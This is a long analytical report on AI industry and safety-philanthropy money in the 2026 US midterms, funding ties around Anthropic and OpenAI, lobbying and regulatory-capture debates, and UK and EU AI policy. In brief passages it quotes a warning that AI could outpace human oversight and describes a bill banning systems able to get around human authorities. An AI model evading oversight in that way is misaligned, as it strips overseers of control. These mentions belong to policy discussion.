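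Most of these defeats came in an election that went badly for Republicans nearly everywhere, so they don't show that AI money hurt the candidates. Public First's successes are also weak evidence that its money helped. Rutinel ran as a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats and might have beaten Evans anyway.

### Why win rates say little about influence

Bloomberg counted 41 winners among 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future. A group can get a win rate that high by choosing candidates who are already likely to win. In a hypothetical case, a group that backs 40 candidates with a 95% chance each and eight with a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners, even if its money changes no votes.

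The group spent a good deal on safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), an analysis for the Intercept, found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. By October 26, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and in the general election Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million and Public First $1.1 million. Five percent of the combined $59.2 million is about $3 million. The final share must be somewhat higher, since much of the money for Graham arrived in the last weeks.

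In a safe district, the primary is often the only real contest. Sledge found that most of the networks' primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, so his figure doesn't mean that they avoided every real contest. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that its money had more effect in primaries, where it could make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. It spent about $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a crowded Democratic primary in Illinois. In another Illinois primary, it spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a fraud conviction, who lost after Jobs and Democracy spent about as much against him (AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026)).

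In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the technology writer Molly White separated the competitive general-election races from the safe ones. The side with crypto and AI backing lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. It had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. This is a much better measure than the win rates, but it combines AI with crypto, which spent more. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on one failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

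Three of the nine losses on White's list, in Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, involved only crypto money. The other six involved about $7 million in AI money, more than half of it in Graham's race. Public First put $960,000 behind a losing Republican in Alabama, and most of the remaining AI money came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group outside both main networks. White's count therefore shows that the side backed by tech money often lost close races in 2026, but only one of the nine losses, in South Carolina, was a clear defeat for Leading the Future.

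### Why the totals differ

News reports gave many different totals for AI money in the election, and most of the differences come from what they counted and when.

| Amount | What it covers | Up to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43.3M | AI-focused super PACs in congressional races | Late June | WUWM, from OpenSecrets |
| $48M | AI safety groups and individual donors | Mid-October | Curi |
| $59.2M | The two main networks in congressional races, from FEC records | October 26 | Bot Mutiny, from the Intercept (sum of three figures) |
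| $79M | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Election | Stan, from White's tracker |
| $63M | Public First, by its own count | Election | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54M | Leading the Future | Election | NDTV Profit |

Curi's $48 million is smaller than Public First's $63 million, even though it also includes Guardrails Alliance and donations by individuals. Curi's figure dates from three weeks before the election, but late spending can't explain the gap. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. Another $1.1 million in the general election brought Public First's spending on federal races to roughly $24 million by October 26, far below $63 million.

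The most likely explanation is that Public First's own figure includes money that doesn't count as spending on federal candidates, such as money for state races, issue advertising, gifts to other committees and perhaps running costs. The $39 million gap is close to the $40 million that Anthropic had given, which could not be spent on federal elections. This may be a coincidence, but it would also fit if Public First Action spent Anthropic's money on its other work and included all of it in the figure.

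Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). It later said it had $140 million in commitments, about twice the total of what it spent (at least $54 million) and what it had left (just over $20 million). Either much of the promised money never arrived, as with Brockman's second gift, or the group spent a lot on things these counts leave out, such as Build American AI.

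All these sums are modest for an American election. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

### Did the money frighten anyone?

An attack on one candidate can influence hundreds of other politicians if it makes them afraid to regulate AI. In February 2026, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said members of both parties were "scared" of a repeat of Fairshake's campaign. He lobbies their offices for tougher rules, so he was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in portraying the industry as intimidating.

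Deterrence is hard to document because a legislator who quietly decides not to write a bill leaves no record. The available evidence suggests that the threat was weak by the end of 2026. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks of the first advertisements against Bores, although they may have made her more willing to weaken it. When Bores conceded, he said that the "AI oligarchs" had set out to make people afraid and had instead learned how ready people were to push back (WYSU (2026)). Brown's victory in Ohio also damaged the reputation of the group that Leading the Future had copied.

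Public opinion changed too. In June, Rogelberg cited a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. By November, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The two surveys asked different questions, and many people who object to a data centre are worried about their electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk. Still, members of Congress now have to weigh the risk of a super PAC attacking them against the risk of angering these voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear the voters more.

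A poll for Guardrails Alliance found that about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. But voters seldom know about such help. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes how groups with names such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy ran ads praising candidates for fighting for local jobs or standing up to drug companies. Because the poll question reveals the donor, it probably exaggerates how much voters would punish a candidate in a real campaign.

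### Whether money buys votes in Congress

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". It counts more than $180 million in gifts to super PACs and nonprofits from AI companies, including Anthropic, and from AI executives and investors. The centre campaigns for limits on election spending, and the total alone can't show what the donors got in return.

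Academic research gives the claim less support than its popularity suggests. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, a 2003 paper by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the results showed no statistically significant effect or one in the wrong direction. Legislators mostly voted in line with their party, their beliefs and their constituents. Such studies are difficult mainly because donors give to people who already agree with them, so contributions and votes would be correlated even if the money changed nothing. Most of this research covered direct contributions of a few thousand dollars, and a super PAC that can spend $8 million against a candidate might have more effect.

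The evidence that money buys access is stronger. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members. The members who would attend were all donors, but the group told only some of the offices this, chosen at random. Those offices were three to four times as likely as the others to provide a senior official. Because the choice was random, donors' preference for friendly legislators can't explain the difference.

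*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) found that, on average across 49 field experiments, campaign contact and advertising changed hardly anyone's choice in general elections. It found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. That supports Leading the Future's decision to spend most of its money on primaries, even if Bores was a poor target.

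Access to lawmakers is more useful to a group trying to stop a law than to one trying to pass it, because a bill has to survive every stage and its opponents need to block it at only one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the election when he said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A few senators willing to take the group's calls could be enough to soften a clause, whatever happened to Graham.

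### What the winners do next

Some of the winners already agreed with the group that backed them. Andy Barr, a Republican whom Leading the Future supported for the Senate in Kentucky, said in March that he favoured overriding state AI laws. Wiener and Rutinel had written AI laws before Public First spent anything on their campaigns. If they press for similar laws in Congress, that will show that Public First chose its candidates well, but it will be evidence of influence only if the group's money helped them win.

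Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida shows that a candidate can accept a group's help and then oppose its funders on the issue they care about most, though it is only one case. Pigman (2026) reported in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that Leading the Future planned early in 2026 to spend millions on the campaign. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds. He won, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. A governor has good reason to want states to keep their powers, and this seems to have mattered more to him than the money.

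Congress will provide more cases if it votes in 2027 on preemption, which would determine whether states may keep stronger AI laws than the federal one. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat and one of the largest beneficiaries of Leading the Future, has called for federal guardrails so that AI develops "carefully and transparently". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, emphasised innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the group's position. A preemption vote would force both to choose. The most informative comparison would be with Democrats from similar districts who held similar views before the campaign and received no support from either network.

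## AI companies and their staff as funders

AI companies and their employees give to charities, think tanks and super PACs, and safety philanthropists have funded and invested in AI companies. Critics suspect these ties explain why safety groups favour rules that the largest companies can easily afford. Many of the best-known ties have ended, but Anthropic's stock market launch in 2026 has created much larger ones.

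### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything the money would pay for. Open Philanthropy staff thought that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

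Open Philanthropy disclosed a conflict of interest in the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the companies most worth building close relationships with. In August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures with its grants, and it removed most of the old ones from its website.

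The board seat gave Karnofsky access, and he planned to visit about once a week to encourage safety research and work on future policy problems. It's hard to tell how much he influenced OpenAI. The Amodeis left in late 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). That suggests the partnership had limited effect on OpenAI's direction, though OpenAI might have neglected safety more without it.

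Some effective altruists worry that the grant also helped OpenAI grow. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a participant who had talked to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the money, but would probably have had to raise its next round before 2019. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would then have been successful enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. That question is harder to answer, because a company that runs short of money two years early may get much worse terms.

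### Which ties to Anthropic remain

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit they have not publicly identified. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that the stake was worth $500 million in November 2025 and might be as much as 0.8% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market launch, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion.

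Moskovitz says he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares, and the transfer is a good answer to the charge that he funds AI policy work to enrich himself. But his philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. A law that halved Anthropic's value could cost the philanthropy billions, so some conflict of interest remains, even if nobody involved thinks about it that way.

| Tie | Began | Latest known status |
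|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | 2017 | Three-year grant; term over |
| Karnofsky on OpenAI's board | 2017 | Left in 2021 |
| Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president | Engaged by March 2017 | Married |
| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | 2021 | Moved to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy on Anthropic's board | By October 2023 | Left in 2024 |
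| Jason Matheny of RAND on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | September 2023 | Left in December 2023 |
| Karnofsky on Anthropic's staff | January 2025 | Still there in March 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine of CNAS on the Trust | 2025 | Still a trustee in July 2026 |

Karnofsky's move matters most for how Anthropic governs itself. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models, and led the rewrite that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Muehlhauser directed Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants while he sat on Anthropic's board. He gave up the seat to focus on that work, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in Anthropic.

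The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic, can appoint and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this power would grow until the trustees chose a majority of the board, although a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees, including Matheny. He was a trustee when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, after RAND had made recommendations for it. RAND said it had reviewed his seat for conflicts and that he had no financial stake. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

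Fontaine is now in much the same position as Matheny was. He runs a think tank that advises the government on AI and gets money from Coefficient Giving, and he helps choose the directors of a company with a great deal at stake in that advice. Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California working group whose report shaped SB 53. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, about seven months after the report came out, so the seat probably did not influence the report, but the appointment gives critics another example of how small this circle is.

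### Founders and employees as donors

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the value of those shares at $37.8 billion in March 2026. By November they were worth $112 billion at the IPO's launch price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares, and about half of its staff take part. Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so these donations have barely begun to affect AI safety groups.

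Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI policy. Many of the likely donors care about global health or animal welfare, and Transformer quotes David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, as saying that very rich people often give little at first. But even a small share would change the field. If the founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, AI safety would get $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

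Much of this money may pass through advisers that already dominate the field. Coefficient Giving is popular with Anthropic's executives, though Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Longview is also well placed to receive some of the money.

Anthropic will keep control of a further 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the launch valuation, through a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that, unlike a private foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or publish a tax return. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities and not use its equity for lobbying or political gifts. That promise doesn't appear to rule out grants to think tanks, which could still give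 the company some influence over policy.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owned 26% of the company after its restructuring in 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has the most direct conflict of interest of any large funder in the field, because it controls an AI company and its wealth depends on that company's value. A think tank that wanted strict limits on OpenAI's models would have good reason to hesitate before applying for a grant.

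So far, Anthropic employees' political donations have mostly matched their employer's position. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to campaigns for four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Workers elsewhere in the industry seem more willing to oppose their employers. OpenAI employees pressed the company over its links to Leading the Future. Technology workers also paid for much of Guardrails Alliance, though the public figures do not show how many of them worked for companies on the other side.

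A stricter test is whether Anthropic's staff will fund groups that want to stop the company from building its most advanced models. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Many funders would refuse simply because the group demands a halt, so the refusal doesn't show that Coefficient Giving was motivated by Anthropic's interests. But employees whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock would lose a great deal if PauseAI succeeded, so few are likely to fund it.

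### Who pays the people who check the companies

Anthropic's policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and says the reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that this is difficult because many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the likely reviewers and could become a major source of donations to them.

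Groups that review AI companies' work differ on whether to accept money from the companies and their staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told the publication Transformer that it is stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026, neither the Center for AI Safety nor FAR.AI had a published policy on donations from AI company employees.

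In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR was compromised because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help pay for foundations that support it. His post drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz's philanthropy has an interest in Anthropic's value, but to support his claim Bass would also need evidence that METR treated Anthropic more gently than other companies, for instance by comparing its reports on Anthropic with those on OpenAI. METR's independence matters more now because Anthropic agreed, also in September, to give it eight weeks of access to employees and internal transcripts.

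Journalists who cover the field have similar ties. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which has reported much of what the public knows about AI money in politics. The site discloses this funding. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes no money from companies that develop the most advanced AI and currently refuses personal donations from their employees. Transformer has published unflattering reports about Public First, which is some evidence that its funding doesn't determine its coverage.

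### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests at the public's expense. Deborah Raji objected to the 2023 licensing plans on these grounds. Suresh Venkatasubramanian agreed with her that any limits on who could work on "risky" AI would put the leaders in "the pole position", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Senator Ted Cruz went further in his 2024 complaint about experts on loan to the government, accusing large AI companies of using them to advance an "anti-competitive agenda", the Washington Examiner reported. Open Philanthropy's reply was again that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones.

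The strength of each argument depends on which companies a law covers. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing, and the smallest company covered pays 1%. The exemption removes most of Raji's objection, though a company just above the threshold still pays a larger share of its revenue than OpenAI does.

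It also matters whether the government can keep a company out of the market. A licensing office can refuse an applicant, and established companies may be able to persuade it to set standards that suit them. Under SB 53, companies don't need the state's approval before they start. So the critics had a fairly strong case against the licensing plans of 2023, but they have a much weaker one against the disclosure laws that California and New York passed.

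The companies' own behaviour is a useful check. If safety rules mainly protected the leading companies, one would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to support the same ones. They have seldom done so:

- On licensing in 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI was in favour, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was against.
- Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI only submitted comments on SB 53.
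- In the 2026 elections Anthropic and OpenAI's president gave money to opposing networks.

Both companies may still have acted partly out of self-interest. When Altman asked for licences in 2023, OpenAI was the clear leader and had the most to gain from a barrier to entry. Anthropic had a commercial reason to endorse SB 53, since it already did most of what the law requires. In its statement on its gift to Public First Action, Anthropic said it also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against "distillation attacks", in which someone uses one company's model to train a cheaper copy. There is a national security case for both policies, and they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

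Each company generally seems to support rules that cost it less than they cost its rivals. This is ordinary business lobbying, and it can produce good laws as well as bad ones. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 doesn't fit the stronger charge that AI companies invented safety rules to crush start-ups, because a company with that aim would want the rules to cover small developers, and SB 53 mostly spares them. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected to leaving them out.

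### Lobbying budgets

Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, by Transformer's count. That is about three and a half times what safety groups probably spent on direct advocacy that year, which was about $14 million. But the $14 million figure rests on one person's best guess, and the wider range given by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy would put it between about $6 million and $85 million.

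The two sets of figures also cover different things. Meta and Google lobby on privacy, competition law and other issues as well as AI, so their totals overstate what they spend opposing AI rules. The estimate for safety groups includes state-level work and appeals to the public, which federal lobbying reports leave out. If the central guess is right, safety groups spent more than twice the $6 million that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying. The technology industry as a whole far outspends safety groups, but Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies people most often accuse of capturing the debate, probably do not outspend them.

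Lobbying reports also omit most of what Anthropic spends on politics, so a comparison based only on them would make the company look like a minor participant. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had given Public First Action about $40 million, several times what it and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

### The Trump administration and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture and blamed it for the wave of state AI laws. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because so many were its customers. Amodei made the stronger argument about SB 53. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in the state laws, since advocacy groups sponsored both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Anthropic had worked to weaken.

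The disputes became more serious in 2026. In June Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models during a disagreement with the administration over their cybersecurity, and it has also fought the Pentagon in court over how the military may use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. If Anthropic tried to capture federal regulators, it has had little success. But Sacks's charge was mainly about the states, where Anthropic did get a law it could easily accept.

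Sacks criticised the Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, after he had left office. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic had put 20% of its equity into a limited liability company and that "whether it serves the public good remains to be seen". He seems to have confused two figures. The limited liability company gets 5%, and 20% is roughly what Anthropic expects all its public-benefit commitments to total, including the founders' and employees' gifts. His doubt about whether the fund will serve the public is still fair, because Anthropic decides what to disclose about it.

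Critics of Anthropic often treat it as an arm of effective altruism. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, but Dario Amodei and Clark have both signed a public pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, a very small part of its workforce, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

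The movement's formal role in Anthropic's governance has shrunk. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, left the Trust in January 2026. Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust, is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. He serves with Fontaine, Cuéllar and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July.

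## Britain and the European Union

Election money is less useful to AI campaigners in Britain and the European Union than in the United States. British law caps what parties, candidates and outside groups may spend on elections, and the officials who draft EU laws do not run for office. People who want AI rules in Britain or the EU mostly advise governments or lobby legislators directly. In Britain, expert advisers helped build a well-funded institute that tests AI models, but the country still has no law on the most advanced systems. The EU has such a law, and outside experts drafted the code that explains how companies can comply.

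### The summit and the institute

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a TIME article carried by Magzter, he surprised them by asking why they had signed a declaration, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that compared the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit on AI safety that he was planning for November. His question is good evidence that the center influenced the political agenda, though he might have ignored the declaration if the chief executives had not signed it.

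In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a government taskforce on advanced AI. Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times in April about a race to build "God-like AI". In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised him the kind of freedom to act quickly that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic.

When Hogarth arrived, his department employed one researcher specialising in the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that it had recruited people from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, among others. Its outside partners included Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, the model-testing group ARC Evals (now METR), and a RAND team that included Jeff Alstott, who had circulated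 a licensing plan in Washington that spring. Open Philanthropy had funded at least three of these four. But the taskforce also worked with a cybersecurity firm, and it borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project to study how AI affects society.

The taskforce's advisory board had seven members at first: the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, three national security officials, a doctor, and Matt Clifford, who was Sunak's "sherpa" for the summit, according to Lawfare's *Matt Clifford on China, AI Safety, and Entrepreneurship*. Critics objected to the members' business ties. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, pointed out that two DeepMind founders had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. Byline Times (2023) published the group's argument that private interests and effective altruists might have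 too much influence over the taskforce. The investment is a fair reason to ask how Clifford handled matters that affected DeepMind, but it does not show that he favoured the company. Taskforce appointees had to follow their department's usual conflict-of-interest policy.

Other experts lost their access as the summit approached, when the government dismissed a board of eight independent advisers once expected to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

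Hogarth's team can't have given Sunak the idea for the summit, because he was already planning it in May. Sunak also had his own political reasons. The Institute for Government wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the effort he put into it suggested he was thinking about his legacy. The case that a think tank influenced the government is also weak. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute proposed a national laboratory to research and test AI safety, which resembles what the government built, but the government had already announced the taskforce in April.

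The experts had a much clearer influence on what came next. At the summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Hogarth's recruits had set up the institute's testing work from inside the government, and most were on the government's payroll, unlike the Horizon fellows in Congress.

### An adviser without powers

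The institute's budget is about eight times its American counterpart's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop a company from releasing one. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any duty to report incidents. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

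The institute does have the prime minister's attention. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on November 29 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day he read their main conclusion to a parliamentary committee: they believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that nobody has reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

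Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute will propose international standards for the G20 to discuss. Its letter shaped how he described the danger but did not put AI on his G20 agenda, because he had promised a global code on AI at his party conference weeks earlier. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists a cybersecurity bill among his domestic plans but no bill on the most advanced AI.

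### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Since late 2024 its staff have contacted British legislators one by one, mostly without an introduction. They brief the legislators on the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a public statement. The most detailed account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

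By May 5, 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, 125 legislators had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff members did this work. Of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign, nearly half signed afterwards. ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives, but the roughly 10,000 emails sent this way produced only about five to ten signatures.

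lgonza put the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That seems to count the devolved signatories while leaving their legislatures out of the total. The 93 at Westminster are between 6% and 7% of its members.

ControlAI still gained signatures quickly, at about 94 a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that also asks legislators to back a specific position. But the statement MPs sign asks for less than ControlAI's full position. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could sign it by agreeing with her party's promise, without supporting a ban.

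The campaign then moved on to legislation:

- In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.
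- In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported.
- Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, in a letter that ControlAI published. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

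According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI system that could seriously damage British security by displacing or getting around the human authorities responsible for it. The bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such a system. It may be hard to tell whether a system has this ability before it is finished.

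ControlAI wrote the text of the bill but has much less influence on the government. Ministers don't support the bill, and backbenchers' bills rarely pass without their help. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that Britain lacks the power and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already makes it illegal to train the most advanced models there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but the law doesn't ban training advanced models.

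Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" shows how much support a campaign in Parliament may need to succeed. It won the backing of 412 MPs for a climate law, and the government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began. The campaign had more than 100 allied organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI has shown that a small team can win over legislators quickly, but it has not yet made it politically damaging for the government to refuse a bill.

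The public knows little about who pays for this work. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn as one of ControlAI's backers but gives no amount. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as leading the effort through ControlAI. As a former Labour MP, she can give the group access to politicians that Tallinn's money can't.

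### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict rules, but the proposal had none for general-purpose models, which companies can build into thousands of products. Starting that year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that the Act should cover these models.

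In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the national governments' negotiations in the EU Council, proposed leaving general-purpose AI largely outside the Act. France, the next chair, proposed duties for it in May 2022. This was six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release can't explain why governments first took up the issue. FLI's campaign may be part of the explanation, but smaller companies that build products on general-purpose models also wanted the models' developers to carry more of the legal burden.

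There is better evidence of FLI's influence on the European Parliament. In April 2023 twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act published a response to FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They rejected the letter's more alarmist claims but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and promised rules designed for the models behind products like ChatGPT. They did not back a pause, but they cited FLI's letter as a reason to act. That month more than 50 AI experts, including prominent critics of talk about extinction, also urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI.

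OpenAI objected in 2022, telling EU officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French AI company, had lobbied for lighter regulation with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister. FLI and many other civil society groups campaigned to keep the rules.

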